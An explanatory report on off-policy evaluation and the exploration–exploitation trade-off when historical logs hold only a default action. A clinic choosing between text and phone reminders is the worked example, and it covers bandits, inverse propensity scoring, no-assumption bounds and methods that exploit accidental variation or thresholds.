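# Exploration and exploitation when the historical record contains only a default action

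## What is the problem, and which terms does it need?

The exploration–exploitation trade-off is a problem in statistics, economics and machine learning. Someone who chooses repeatedly among several actions can exploit what they know by taking the one that looks best so far, or explore by trying another to find out how good it is. Exploring may give a worse result now but lead to better choices later. The trade-off is extreme when an organisation has always done the same thing, because its records then describe that action in detail and no others.

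Suppose a clinic texts every patient the day before an appointment. It has done this for 10,000 appointments, and patients attended 6,000 of them. The clinic has never tried a phone call. A call might work better, since it is harder to ignore and the patient can rebook on the spot. But it might work worse, since many people do not answer numbers they do not recognise.

The clinic can switch to calls for everybody, keep texting everybody, or call some patients and text the rest. If calls would bring in 70% of patients, switching would gain about 1,000 attended appointments over the next 10,000. If they would bring in 50%, switching would lose about 1,000. The 10,000 old outcomes fit both cases equally well. Texting everybody would yield about 6,000 attended appointments in either case, but the clinic would learn nothing about calls. Calling 500 randomly chosen patients would gain or lose only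 about 50 appointments and give the clinic 500 outcomes from calls. This example leaves out the staff time that calls take, which the clinic could subtract from the benefit.

### The clinic's problem in standard terms

An *action* is something a decision-maker can do with a case. The clinic has two actions, text and call. Text is the *default action*, the one the clinic has always taken. Call is an *alternative*, an available action that does not appear in its records. The *reward* is a number that measures how good an outcome was, here 1 for an attended appointment and 0 for a missed one. The mean reward of a text in the records is therefore 0.60, and 10,000 outcomes make that figure precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.59 to 0.61.

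The *context* is what the clinic knows about a case before it chooses, such as the patient's age, the distance to the clinic and any earlier missed appointments. A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each context. "Text everybody" is a policy that gives texting probability 1 in every context. Another policy gives calling probability 0.2 and texting probability 0.8 for patients with two missed appointments, and always texts everyone else.

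A *log* is the stored record of past cases. *Semi-supervised Batch Learning From Logged Data* (2022) says that an entry normally holds the context, the action, the feedback (the reward) and the *propensity*. The *logging policy* is the policy that produced the log, and the propensity is the probability with which it chose that action in that context. Under the rule with the 0.2 probability, the propensity of a call is 0.2 for a patient with two missed appointments and 0 for the others. Under the rule the clinic has actually followed, the propensity of a text is 1 and that of a call is 0 for every patient. The *support* of the logging policy is the set of actions to which it gave a probability above zero, and here it contains only the text.

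Two further terms concern the future. The *horizon* is the number of future decisions to which what the clinic learns will apply. If it expects to replace its whole booking system after another 10,000 appointments, the horizon is 10,000, however long the log is. *Regret* is the reward lost by not having taken the best action from the start. For a horizon of n decisions, with mean rewards μ(text) and μ(call) and with X₁ to Xₙ as the rewards the clinic collects, the expected regret is

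R(n) = n · max[μ(text), μ(call)] − E[X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ].

If calls have a mean of 0.70, a clinic that texts for the whole horizon has a regret of 10,000 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 1,000 attended appointments. If calls have a mean of 0.50, the same clinic has a regret of zero, and one that tries 500 calls before going back to texts has a regret of 50. The clinic that only texts cannot calculate its regret, because the formula contains μ(call) and its log would be the same in both cases.

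When the better action depends on the context, the benchmark has to depend on it too. In *Woodroofe's One-Armed Bandit Problem Revisited*, Goldenshluger and Zeevi (2009) measure regret against an "oracle", an imaginary policy that knows the unknown quantity and picks the better action for each context as it arrives. For the clinic, this policy might be to call patients who live far away and text the rest.

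### One outcome seen, the other missing

Each appointment has two *potential outcomes*, one if the patient gets a text and one if the patient gets a call. Since the reward is either 0 or 1, there are four types of patient: those who would come either way, those who would come only after a text, those who would come only after a call, and those who would miss the appointment either way. Sending a text reveals only the outcome after a text. The 6,000 attended appointments in the log therefore include both patients who would come either way and patients who would come only after a text, while the 4,000 missed ones include both patients who would miss either way and patients who would have come after a call. The mean reward for calling minus the mean reward for texting equals the share of patients who need a call minus the share who need a text, but neither share can be determined from the log.

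*Problem of causal inference* illustrates the point with a patient named Joyce, who would live another four years on the standard treatment but only one year after a new operation. If her doctors give her the standard treatment, they see that she lives four years but never learn how long she would have lived after the operation. This is the fundamental problem of causal inference, which the same text traces to Rubin's 1974 work and to Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). The problem can't be solved for a single patient, but a clinic can estimate average effects by randomly choosing which patients to call and which to text, because each group can then stand in for the other. If the clinic has texted everybody, it has no called patients for comparison.

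Ordinary prediction does not have this difficulty. Suppose the clinic trains a model to forecast which of its texted patients will miss their appointments. Each patient comes or does not come, whatever the forecast was, and that outcome is enough to mark either forecast right or wrong. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) contrasts this situation, called supervised learning, with learning from a log of past actions. In supervised learning, the data include the correct answer, so an analyst can compute the loss of any answer the model might have given. In a log of actions, only the action taken has a score. Such a log is biased, because it over-represents whatever the old system favoured, and incomplete, because it has no feedback on the other actions. The clinic's log is the extreme case of both faults because it contains only the default action.

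The clinic cannot reliably treat the second situation like the first by fitting a model that predicts the reward from the context and the action, then choosing whichever of "text" and "call" has the higher prediction. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) gives an example in which one action occurs a million times in the data and another a hundred times. A fitting procedure that trades off errors between the two will work almost entirely to reduce errors on the common action, but the final choice may still be the rare action, whose estimate is poor. The paper adds that the problem is worse when an action never occurs. The model will usually still produce a number for "call", but because the data contain no calls, that number can only come from the model's built-in assumptions.

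How serious the gap is depends on what a decision-maker sees after acting. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) contrasts an investor with a news website. The investor buys one stock each morning and can look up that evening how every other stock did, which is *full feedback*. The website shows a reader one headline and records only whether the reader clicked on it, which is *bandit feedback*. An investor who has held the same share for twenty years can calculate from public prices what any other share would have earned. The clinic has bandit feedback, so it can't calculate from its years of texting what another action would have achieved.

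### The bandit problem

The *multi-armed bandit problem* is the standard mathematical model of repeated choice under bandit feedback. Slivkins describes a basic version with K actions, called arms, and T rounds. In each round, an algorithm picks one arm and observes a reward between 0 and 1 for that arm only. Each arm's rewards come from its own fixed probability distribution, which the algorithm does not know. The algorithm aims to maximize its total reward over the T rounds. For the clinic, K is 2 and T is the horizon.

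The basic version assumes that today's choice does not change tomorrow's rewards. That assumption might not hold in the clinic, where patients may grow used to text messages and stop reading them, or may come to expect calls after receiving one.

*Exploitation* means choosing the action that looks best on present knowledge. *Exploration* means choosing an action partly to learn its value. The two conflict because a round spent on one arm yields no information about the others. As Slivkins notes, an algorithm that always picks arm 1 cannot determine whether arm 2 is better. But every round on a worse arm adds to the regret, so an algorithm can also explore too much. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) connects this to potential outcomes by describing each round as an update to the algorithm's information about counterfactual outcomes, which are the outcomes of actions it could have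 taken instead.

Textbook versions usually start with no data on any arm. *On the Benefits of Free Exploration for Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes the traditional problem this way and lists a newer group of algorithms that begin from historical data. The clinic starts with 10,000 observations on one arm and none on the other. This is close to an older model, the *one-armed bandit*, in which the learner knows the reward distribution of one arm in advance and must learn that of the other. Goldenshluger and Zeevi study this case.

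In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) model a choice between a default action and a set of alternatives. In their example, a fictional company has a web page that its engineers have refined over years. Its manager suspects that other designs would earn more but cannot afford a large drop in revenue while testing them. The paper begins by treating the default's mean reward as known, which they consider reasonable when the default has long been in use. For the clinic, this means taking 0.60 as the default's mean reward, which is valid as long as future patients resemble past ones.

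### Thompson and Robbins

The problem began in medicine, when Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, worked out how to judge from small samples which of two treatments is more likely to be better. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, calls this the first statement of the two-armed problem. In a passage Jacko quotes, Thompson saw no objection to using data, "however meagre", to guide action before more data arrived. He thought this mattered most where data accumulate slowly or the individuals treated are valuable.

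Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed the problem again, apparently unaware of Thompson's work. A player has two coins of unknown bias, may make n tosses and wins a dollar for each head. The player doesn't have to declare which coin is better, only decide which to toss next. One rule is to pick a coin at random and stick to it. In the worst case, this loses an average of 50 cents per toss compared with always tossing the better coin. Another rule is to keep the same coin after a head and switch after a tail, which over a long run loses an average of at most 17.2 cents per toss. Robbins attributed these losses, which are the regret per decision, to "ignorance of the true state of affairs". He also proved that some rules bring the average loss down to zero in the long run, provided the player keeps tossing both coins at preset times that are sparse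 but never end.

Applied to the clinic, Robbins's stay-or-change rule would lose about 4 attended appointments per 100 in the long run, whether calls have a mean of 0.70 or 0.50. Texting everybody loses 10 per 100 in the first case and none in the second. So a crude learning rule can do worse than the old habit of texting everybody when that habit happens to be right.

Neither Thompson nor Robbins used the terms "arm" or "bandit". The earliest use of "two-armed bandit" that Jacko finds is in a 1956 paper by Bradt and colleagues. Lai and Siegmund (2018), in *Herbert Robbins*, explain the term with an imagined slot machine that has several arms, each with its own unknown payout.

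### Three kinds of log

Robbins's player starts with two untossed coins. Most organisations start with a log, and what they can do with it depends on how they chose their actions while it was filling up. The clinic could have produced its 10,000 records in any of these ways:

| Kind of log | What the clinic would have done | Propensity of a call | What the log holds about calls |
|---|---|---|---|
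| Every action randomised | Toss a fair coin for each patient | 0.5 for everyone | Outcomes from patients of every sort |
| Several actions, fixed rules | Call patients over 70, text the others | 1 over 70, 0 otherwise | Outcomes from patients over 70 only |
| One action | Text everybody | 0 for everyone | Nothing |

The randomised log is the easiest to reuse. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) includes an exercise in which students test bandit algorithms on a log of news articles that a website showed to readers uniformly at random. When the algorithm's choice matches the article in the log, the student counts the reward and divides it by the propensity, which is the probability that the website would show that article. This correction is called inverse propensity weighting. With K articles the propensity is 1/K, so each matched reward is multiplied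 by K to make up for the rounds in which the choices did not match.

A log made by fixed rules contains several actions but is a poor basis for comparing them. If the clinic calls only patients over 70, the gap in attendance between called and texted patients mixes the effect of the call with the effect of age. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* deals with logs of this general type, in which the system's choice depended on the user's query. Such a log may still be of some use, for instance if the age limit once moved from 75 to 70, so that 72-year-olds received texts one year and calls the next.

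This report is about logs that contain a single action, such as the clinic's, and a log of that kind does not allow this. For every patient, the propensity is 1 for the text and 0 for any other action. A larger log would have the same problem. Another 10,000 text reminders would narrow the margin of error on the text's attendance rate from about 1.0 to about 0.7 percentage points, but the log would still contain no calls.

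## What can a log of the default alone say about an alternative?

The clinic's log gives an attendance rate of about 0.60 after a text, but it is compatible with any rate from 0 to 1 after a call. Some standard methods for reusing logs still produce an estimate for calls, and that estimate can look very precise.

### Two worlds with the same log

We can treat the two earlier cases as worlds that differ only in how many patients would attend after a call, 70% in the first and 50% in the second.

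The probability of any particular log is a product with three factors for each appointment i:

P(log) = ∏ p(xᵢ) · π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) · p(rᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the context, aᵢ the action, rᵢ the reward and π₀ the logging policy. Every action in the clinic's log is a text, and π₀(text | xᵢ) is always 1. The product therefore reduces to the probabilities of the patients' contexts and of their responses to a text, which are the same in both worlds. It does not include μ(call), the mean reward of a call.

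The two worlds therefore produce any given log with the same probability, so a method that estimates from the log will give each answer equally often in both. An estimate of 0.70 is right in the first world and off by 0.20 in the second. An estimate of 0.60 is off by 0.10 in both, which is the smallest worst-case error any single estimate can have.

Economists call this an identification problem. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) says that such a problem occurs when a set of assumptions, combined with unlimited observations from a given sampling process, does not reveal the quantity of interest. Sampling error is different because it shrinks as the log grows.

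Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, turned the two-worlds argument into a lower limit on error. They asked how large the expected squared error of even the best estimator must be in the worst case, when mean rewards can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For a policy that always takes one action, the error is at least

¼ · (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the propensity of that action and n is the number of records. The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that the log contains no example of the action. With p = 0.05, this limit falls to about 0.0015 after 100 records, and ordinary sampling error soon matters more. With p = 0 it stays at ¼ however long the log is. A squared error of ¼ means an error of 0.5, which is also the most the clinic could be wrong by if it ignored its log and guessed that half of all called patients would attend.

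### Bounds without assumptions

An analyst who cannot estimate a quantity may still be able to say which values are possible. Manski (1999), in *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, derived such bounds without any assumption about how people came to get their treatments or how they respond to them. The mean reward of an action over all patients is a weighted average of two groups. The log shows the outcomes of those who received the action. For those who did not, the mean could be anything between the lowest possible reward, K₀, and the highest, K₁. If P(a) is the share of patients who received action a and m(a) is their mean reward, then

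m(a) · P(a) + K₀ · [1 − P(a)] ≤ μ(a) ≤ m(a) · P(a) + K₁ · [1 − P(a)].

For a text, P is 1 and both ends equal 0.60. For a call, P is 0, so the lower end is 0 and the upper end is 1. The effect of switching from texts to calls, μ(call) − μ(text), therefore lies between −0.60 and +0.40.

Without any data, the effect could lie anywhere between −1 and +1, so the log halves the range. Logging more text reminders would make the 0.60 estimate more precise, but the range would still be 1 wide. Manski shows that, without further assumptions, the range for a difference between two treatments cannot be narrower than K₁ − K₀, so it always includes zero.

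That holds even for a log in which the clinic tossed a coin to decide whether to call each patient. Such a log is more useful because the coin toss justifies assuming that the called patients respond to calls as the whole population would. The same assumption does no harm in the clinic's actual log, but it doesn't help, because it equates the mean reward of a call for everybody with the mean among patients who received one, and no patient did.

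The bounds also need known limits on the reward. Attendance meets this condition because it is either 0 or 1. Lordan and Nobari (2025), in *Finite-Sample Nonparametric Bounds with an Application to the Causal Effect*, point out that data on firms often violate it because a few firms have extreme outcomes. If the clinic measured income per appointment and could not name a maximum, it would have no upper bound for calls.

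The log bounds a policy's value more tightly when the policy calls only a few patients. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 appointments were for patients with two earlier missed appointments, and that 400 of these appointments were attended after a text. A policy that calls this group and texts everyone else would keep the 5,600 attended appointments from the other patients and add between 0 and 1,000 from the group, so its value lies between 0.56 and 0.66. Agarwal and Kakade (2019) state in their lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* that if a new policy and the logging policy systematically disagree on a fraction ε of contexts, an error proportional to ε is in general unavoidable.

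A clinic that accepts these bounds still has to choose without knowing whether calls are better, and reasonable rules for choosing disagree. The maximin rule selects the action with the best worst case, which is the text, because its attendance rate is 0.60 and the call's could be 0. The minimax-regret rule minimises the largest possible regret, which is the loss from not taking the better action. Texting everybody would lose 0.4 per appointment if every called patient would attend, and calling everybody would lose 0.6 if none would. Manski's 2025 paper gives a formula for this rule, by which the clinic should call 40% of patients at random. This limits the loss to 0.24 in both extremes. If the clinic had good reason to believe the call's rate lay between 0.5 and 0.7, the same formula would give 50%.

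### Inverse propensity scoring

*Off-policy evaluation* is the estimation of one policy's value from a log that another policy produced. A standard method for it is *inverse propensity scoring* (IPS), the correction that the news-article exercise used. For a new policy π it computes

V̂(π) = (1/n) · Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · rᵢ.

The fraction is the weight of record i. It is large when the new policy would take the recorded action more often than the old policy did. Suppose the clinic had tossed a coin to decide whether to call or text each of 10,000 patients, and 3,500 of the 5,000 it called had attended. To evaluate "always call", IPS would give each called patient a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each texted patient a weight of 0. The estimated attendance rate would be 2 × 3,500 / 10,000 = 0.70.

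IPS gives the right answer on average if the logging policy has *full support* for the new policy. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, define this as the condition that, in every context, π₀ has a nonzero probability of taking each action that π might take. The clinic's log fails this condition for any policy that ever makes a call.

An analyst who applies the formula anyway will not get an error message, because IPS divides by the propensities of the logged actions, which are all 1, and not by the propensity of a call, which is 0. Under "always call" the probability of a text is 0, so each of the 10,000 records has a weight of 0/1 = 0, and the estimate is exactly 0. Because all the terms are identical, their sample variance is also 0, and a routine 95% confidence interval would run from 0 to 0. Taken at face value, the result would mean that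 the clinic can be certain no called patient ever attends.

Now suppose the clinic records 0 for an attended appointment and −1 for a missed one. This doesn't change which policies are better, but the mean reward of a text is now −0.40. The estimate for "always call" is still 0, which is now the best possible score, so a learning algorithm that picks the policy with the highest estimate will switch every patient to calls. In effect, IPS assigns a reward of 0 to every action it has no data on, which is pessimistic or optimistic depending on the scale. In experiments by Sachdeva and colleagues, shifting the rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] made the policies that plain IPS learned much worse.

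Their Proposition 1 gives the size of the error. Let U(x) be the set of actions that the logging policy never takes in context x, and δ(x, a) the mean reward of action a in that context. Then

bias of V̂(π) = −E[ Σ π(a | x) · δ(x, a) ], with the sum over the actions a in U(x).

The bias is the negative of the reward that the new policy would earn from unsupported actions. For "always call" with attendance scored as 1, it is −0.70 in the first world and −0.50 in the second. The clinic cannot subtract the bias, because computing it requires the attendance rate under calling, which is missing from the log.

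The clinic can at least detect the problem by checking the average weight before looking at the estimate. Sachdeva and colleagues define the *support divergence* of a policy as the average probability it gives to unsupported actions, and they prove that this quantity and the expected average weight add up to 1. Under "always call", the average weight is 0, so the support divergence is 1 and the estimate contains no information about the policy. Under a policy that calls one patient in five, the average weight is 0.8 and the support divergence is 0.2.

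How much can a clinic lose by trusting the estimates? Theorem 1 of the same paper considers a learning algorithm that has unlimited data and picks the policy with the highest IPS estimate. For some reward distribution, the policy it picks can fall short of the best one by at least

(r_max − r_min) · D_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards and D_max is the largest support divergence among the policies it may choose from. The proof imagines that every supported action earns the minimum and every unsupported action earns the maximum, so that the algorithm stays with the supported actions and misses the better ones. This construction needs rewards of zero or more. For rewards of zero or less, the reverse construction gives the same limit.

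The formula gives the clinic a possible loss of 1 per appointment, but that worst case allows for texts never working, which the log rules out. Given a text success rate of 0.60, the clinic could lose at most 0.40 per appointment by staying with texts. If it scored missed appointments as −1 and switched to calls, it could lose up to 0.60.

Sachdeva and colleagues illustrate the theorem with rewards between −1 and 0, a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If the bad policy has a support divergence of 0.6 or more, the algorithm may choose it even with unlimited data. Suppose the bad policy takes unsupported actions 60% of the time and each of them earns −1. These actions contribute −0.6 to the policy's true value, but IPS counts them as 0. It therefore estimates the bad policy's value at −0.1, the same as the good policy's, and a slightly larger divergence could make the estimate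 higher.

The paper offers three remedies, which restrict the actions, restrict the policies or fill in the missing rewards, but none of them produces data on an untried action. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, conclude that old data alone cannot in general remove a large bias of this kind, and they propose trying the unsupported actions instead. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, write that existing methods cannot evaluate entirely new actions, and their own method uses data from places that have tried them, such as other hospitals. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) needs no outside data because it uses the natural randomness in which items of a ranked list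 people click, but a patient who receives a single text has no list to choose from.

### Regression models and replay

A regression model seems to avoid the problem, because it needs no propensities. In what the literature calls the *direct method*, the analyst fits a model that predicts the reward from the context and the action, then averages its predictions for a call over all patients. Take a simple model for the clinic:

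predicted attendance = b₀ + b₁ · age + b₂ · call,

where "call" is 1 for a call and 0 for a text. In the log, "call" is 0 in every row, so b₂ is always multiplied by 0 and every value of b₂ fits the data equally well. The software has to settle the matter by some convention. It may drop the variable, or it may use a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero. In both cases b₂ is effectively 0 and the model predicts an average attendance of 0.60 after a call. A decision tree gives the same answer, because it cannot split the data on a column that never varies. The clinic might take this as evidence that calls work exactly as well as texts, when it is only a default setting.

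An analyst could replace the convention with an assumption based on evidence. If a similar clinic saw attendance rise five percentage points with a call, the analyst could assume the same gain here. The estimate would then be 0.65, and it would be only as reliable as that assumption. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) makes the general point, in its own setting, that without assumptions linking the actions, data from a logging policy that lacks full support cannot in general identify the best policy.

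The usual way to check a model is to test it on records it has not seen. Here those records cover only texts, so a model could predict them perfectly and still be wrong about calls by any amount. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) note in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* that even with ordinary logs, it is hard to measure from the data how wrong a model's form is. Agarwal and Kakade explain that more records may not help, because a model of the wrong form can stay biased at any sample size.

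*Doubly robust* estimation combines the two approaches. It starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the model's IPS-weighted errors on the recorded actions. Under "always call" all these weights are 0, so only the model's prediction remains. Sachdeva and colleagues tested this reliance on the model by giving their regression models fewer and fewer input variables. The doubly robust and direct methods became much worse, while a method that used no regression model was unaffected.

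In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2011) developed replay evaluation to test bandit algorithms on past visits to the Yahoo! front page. The evaluator runs the algorithm on one logged event at a time. If the algorithm picks the recorded action, the evaluator keeps the event and gives the algorithm the reward. Otherwise, it discards the event without updating the algorithm. The method assumes that the logging policy picked uniformly at random among K actions, so the evaluator keeps about one event in K. If the clinic had logged 10,000 events, choosing between a text and a call by coin toss each time, it would keep about 5,000.

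If the clinic evaluated the policy "always call" on its actual log, it would keep no events. The average reward would be 0/0, which at least makes the failure obvious. A bandit algorithm that selects a call first does no better. The evaluator discards the event without updating the algorithm, so the algorithm selects a call again at the next event.

The failure is harder to spot with a policy that calls one randomly chosen patient in five and texts the rest. The policy's true value is 0.62 if calls have a mean of 0.70, and 0.58 if they have a mean of 0.50.

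| Method applied to the clinic's log | "Always call" | "Call one in five" |
|---|---|---|
| No-assumption bounds | 0 to 1 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| IPS, attended = 1 and missed = 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| IPS, attended = 0 and missed = −1, converted back to attendance | 1 | 0.68 |
| Regression with the call's coefficient at 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Replay | 0/0 | 0.60 |

The two versions of IPS give exactly the two no-assumption bounds, because one counts every called patient as missing the appointment and the other counts every called patient as attending. Replay gives 0.60 for the milder policy because the roughly 8,000 events it keeps are all texts, so it is measuring the outcome of texting again.

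### What 5% randomisation would have changed

Suppose the clinic had called each patient with probability 0.05 and texted the others. Over 10,000 appointments it would have made about 500 calls, and its logging policy would have had full support for every policy that chooses between calls and texts. If calls have a mean of 0.70, the average over 500 calls has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 0.02. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.66 to 0.74, which excludes the text's mean of 0.60. The estimate for texts would be almost as precise as before, with a standard error still at about 0.005.

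Plain IPS would use the same calls less efficiently. It would weight each call by 1/0.05 = 20. According to the 2014 paper by Li and colleagues, the variance of the estimate is (V₁ + V₂)/n. For "always call", V₁ comes from the variation in patients' responses and equals 0.21/0.05 = 4.2. V₂ comes from the random choice of action and equals 0.49/0.05 − 0.49 = 9.31. The standard error is therefore √(13.51/10,000), or about 0.037.

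The extra error arises because IPS divides by the expected number of calls, not the actual number. If the clinic happened to make 530 calls instead of the expected 500, and 371 of the patients called attended, the simple average would be 371/530 = 0.70, but IPS would give 371/500 = 0.74. The simple average is enough here because every patient has the same chance of a call. If the clinic called some kinds of patient more often than others, it would have to record each patient's probability of a call and adjust the estimate for it.

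Some companies keep logs that include randomized actions and their probabilities. Saito and colleagues released a week of data from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, where a uniformly random policy had produced about 10% of the records. The data include the probability of each recommendation. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) treats choosing such probabilities as a design problem to solve before collecting data.

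If the attendance rate is 0.50 with a call and 0.60 with a text, the clinic's 500 calls would have caused an expected 50 extra missed appointments, on top of the 4,000 it had anyway. Calling only 1% of patients would have reduced the expected extra missed appointments to 10, but with about 100 calls, the standard error of the estimated attendance rate for calls would be roughly 0.05, half the difference between the two rates.

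## When can an alternative be valued without deliberately trying it?

An organisation that never ran an experiment may still have varied its actions by accident. It may also know something about how rewards depend on actions, or have access to another organisation's results. Each of these can replace a deliberate trial under certain assumptions, but most need at least a few outcomes from the alternative.

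### Accidental variation

Suppose the clinic's text service failed on 20 scattered days, and staff called that day's patients instead. The log would then hold 500 calls and 9,500 texts, although nobody meant to test anything. Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008), in *Exploration Scavenging*, show how to use such records. For a policy h that names one action in each context, their estimate is

V̂(h) = Σ rₜ · 1[h(xₜ) = aₜ] / N(aₜ).

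The sum runs over all records. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the policy's action matches the recorded action and 0 otherwise, and N(a) is the number of times action a occurs in the log. These counts replace propensities, which the clinic never set. If 500 patients got a call and 350 of them attended, the estimate for "always call" is 350/500 = 0.70.

The same formula can estimate the value of a policy that calls patients who live far away and texts the rest. If 114 attended appointments followed a call to a distant patient and 4,123 followed a text to a nearby one, the estimate is 114/500 + 4,123/9,500, or about 0.66.

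The method has two conditions. The choice of action must not depend on the current patient, and each action must occur often enough. The clinic would violate the first if its text service tended to fail in snowstorms, when more patients miss appointments anyway. For the second, Langford and colleagues prove that with k actions, T records and probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

Σ √(2 ln(2kT/δ) / N(a)), with the sum over all actions a.

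At 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.29 for the clinic, and the 500 calls contribute 0.23 of that. It is much wider than the usual margin of error because it also holds for logging policies that react to past outcomes. The clinic's actual log contains no calls, so N(call) is 0 and the bound is infinite.

Using every action often is not enough to value a different policy if the choice of action depends on the patient. Suppose half the patients live nearby, always get a text and always miss their appointments, while the other half live far away, always get a call and always attend. The reverse policy, which calls nearby patients and texts distant ones, could have a value of 0 or 1, and the log would be the same in both cases.

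*Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* shows how to use rules that do depend on the patient, provided they changed over time. In the earlier example, the age limit for calls moved from 75 to 70. The paper proves that if this happened halfway through the log, an analyst can treat the records as if one policy had tossed a coin for each 72-year-old. This requires that the patients in both halves come from the same population and that the rules did not depend on the outcomes in the log. The analyst estimates each propensity π̂ from how often the action occurred in that context, then computes

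V̂(h) = (1/n) · Σ rᵢ · 1[h(xᵢ) = aᵢ] / max{π̂(aᵢ | xᵢ), τ}.

The floor τ stops a few rare records from dominating the result. If rewards are never negative and the estimated propensities are accurate, the floor can make a policy look worse than it is but not better. Sixty-year-olds got a text under both age limits, so the log still has no records of calls to them.

Both papers tested their methods on advertising logs. Langford and colleagues used about 20 million records from a Yahoo! system that places several ads on a web page. They assumed that the chance of a click is a factor for the ad's position times a factor for the ad and the page. They estimated that reordering the displayed ads by past click rate would bring 8.6% more clicks than the existing order, and that a random order would bring 1.6% more. Either Yahoo!'s order was slightly worse than random, which would be odd, or the estimates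 were too high. They could be too high because Yahoo! chose its ads according to the page, which violated the first condition. Langford and colleagues report no live test that could settle this.

The later study trained a policy on 35 million ad displays and evaluated it on 19 million later ones. The policy could choose only ads that had ever appeared on the same page. Its estimated click rate was 0.0193, compared with 0.0154 for a random choice among the same ads. An ordinary regression model that could choose any ad scored 0, and a check showed that its choices were implausible. The existing system's actual rate was 0.0213, but the floor lowers the new policy's estimate, so these figures do not show which of the two was better.

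### Thresholds

Many organisations use a fixed cut-off. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* describes an English hospital trust that gave each patient a risk score between 0 and 1, grouped the scores by cut-offs and called high-risk patients first. Suppose our clinic had used a stricter rule, calling every patient with a score of 60 or more out of 100 and texting the rest. Patients who score 59 and 61 are probably similar, but the patient with 59 gets a text and the patient with 61 gets a call. Economists call comparing such cases a regression discontinuity design.

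Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, extend this idea to several actions and many context variables. Their *approximate propensity score* is the average probability of an action in a small neighbourhood of a context, as the neighbourhood shrinks to nothing:

p(a | x) = lim (δ → 0) of the average of π₀(a | x*) over all x* within distance δ of x.

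For a call, this score is 0 if the patient's risk score is below 60, 1 if it is above 60, and ½ if it is exactly 60. When this score is strictly between 0 and 1, the log contains both actions for very similar patients. Comparing the actions is valid if average attendance after each one changes smoothly with the risk score. It would not be valid if, for example, the clinic also offered free transport to patients with risk scores of 60 or more.

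In practice the analyst picks a small distance δ and keeps the records that have both actions within that distance. A regression on these records, which also adjusts for the approximate propensity score, gives β̂, the estimated effect of a call compared with a text. The value of a new policy is then

V̂(π) = (1/n) · Σ { rᵢ + β̂ · [π(call | xᵢ) − π₀(call | xᵢ)] }.

Suppose attendance at the cut-off is 0.50 after a text and 0.58 after a call, so β̂ is 0.08. If lowering the cut-off to 55 adds 600 calls, the formula predicts 48 more attended appointments. If the clinic called all 8,000 patients who now get texts, the formula predicts 640 more.

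The larger prediction holds only if a call has the same effect on every patient. That can't be true if some low-risk patients already attend 95% of the time, because a call cannot raise their attendance by eight points. Without this assumption, as Narita and colleagues point out, β̂ measures the effect only for patients at the cut-off. That estimate is still useful to a clinic that wants to move its cut-off slightly.

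In one of their simulations, a deterministic bandit algorithm produced 50,000 records. Their method had a typical error of about 0.06, compared with 0.34 for a regression model of the wrong form. However, the simulation held differences between actions constant, so it did not test the assumption most likely to fail.

They also applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace that offered a coupon to new customers in the top 80% of predicted benefit. Customers selected for the coupon spent less than the others, by 17% of average spending. Near the cut-off, the estimated effect was positive, between 35% and 92% of average spending depending on the size of the neighbourhood, δ. The narrowest neighbourhood gave the 35% estimate, with a standard error of 59 percentage points, so that estimate is compatible with no effect. Wider neighbourhoods gave more precise estimates but included customers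 who were less alike.

An analyst can assume a limit on how fast attendance changes with the score, instead of a constant effect. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use such a limit to compute upper and lower bounds on a policy's value. Suppose attendance after a call changes by at most 0.01 per point of risk score. At a score of 50, ten points below the cut-off, attendance after a call must lie between 0.48 and 0.68. If attendance after a text rises from 0.50 at a score of 60 to 0.56 at a score of 50, the clinic can't tell whether a call or a text is better at 50. At a score of 58, calls give at least 0.56 and texts about 0.51, so calls are better.

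*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) turns bounds of this kind into a decision rule that changes the existing action only where another action would be an improvement even in the worst case. In the clinic example, worst-case attendance after a call falls by 0.01 for each point below the cut-off, while attendance after a text rises by 0.006. The two are equal at a score of 55, so the clinic would lower its cut-off to 55. These figures ignore sampling error.

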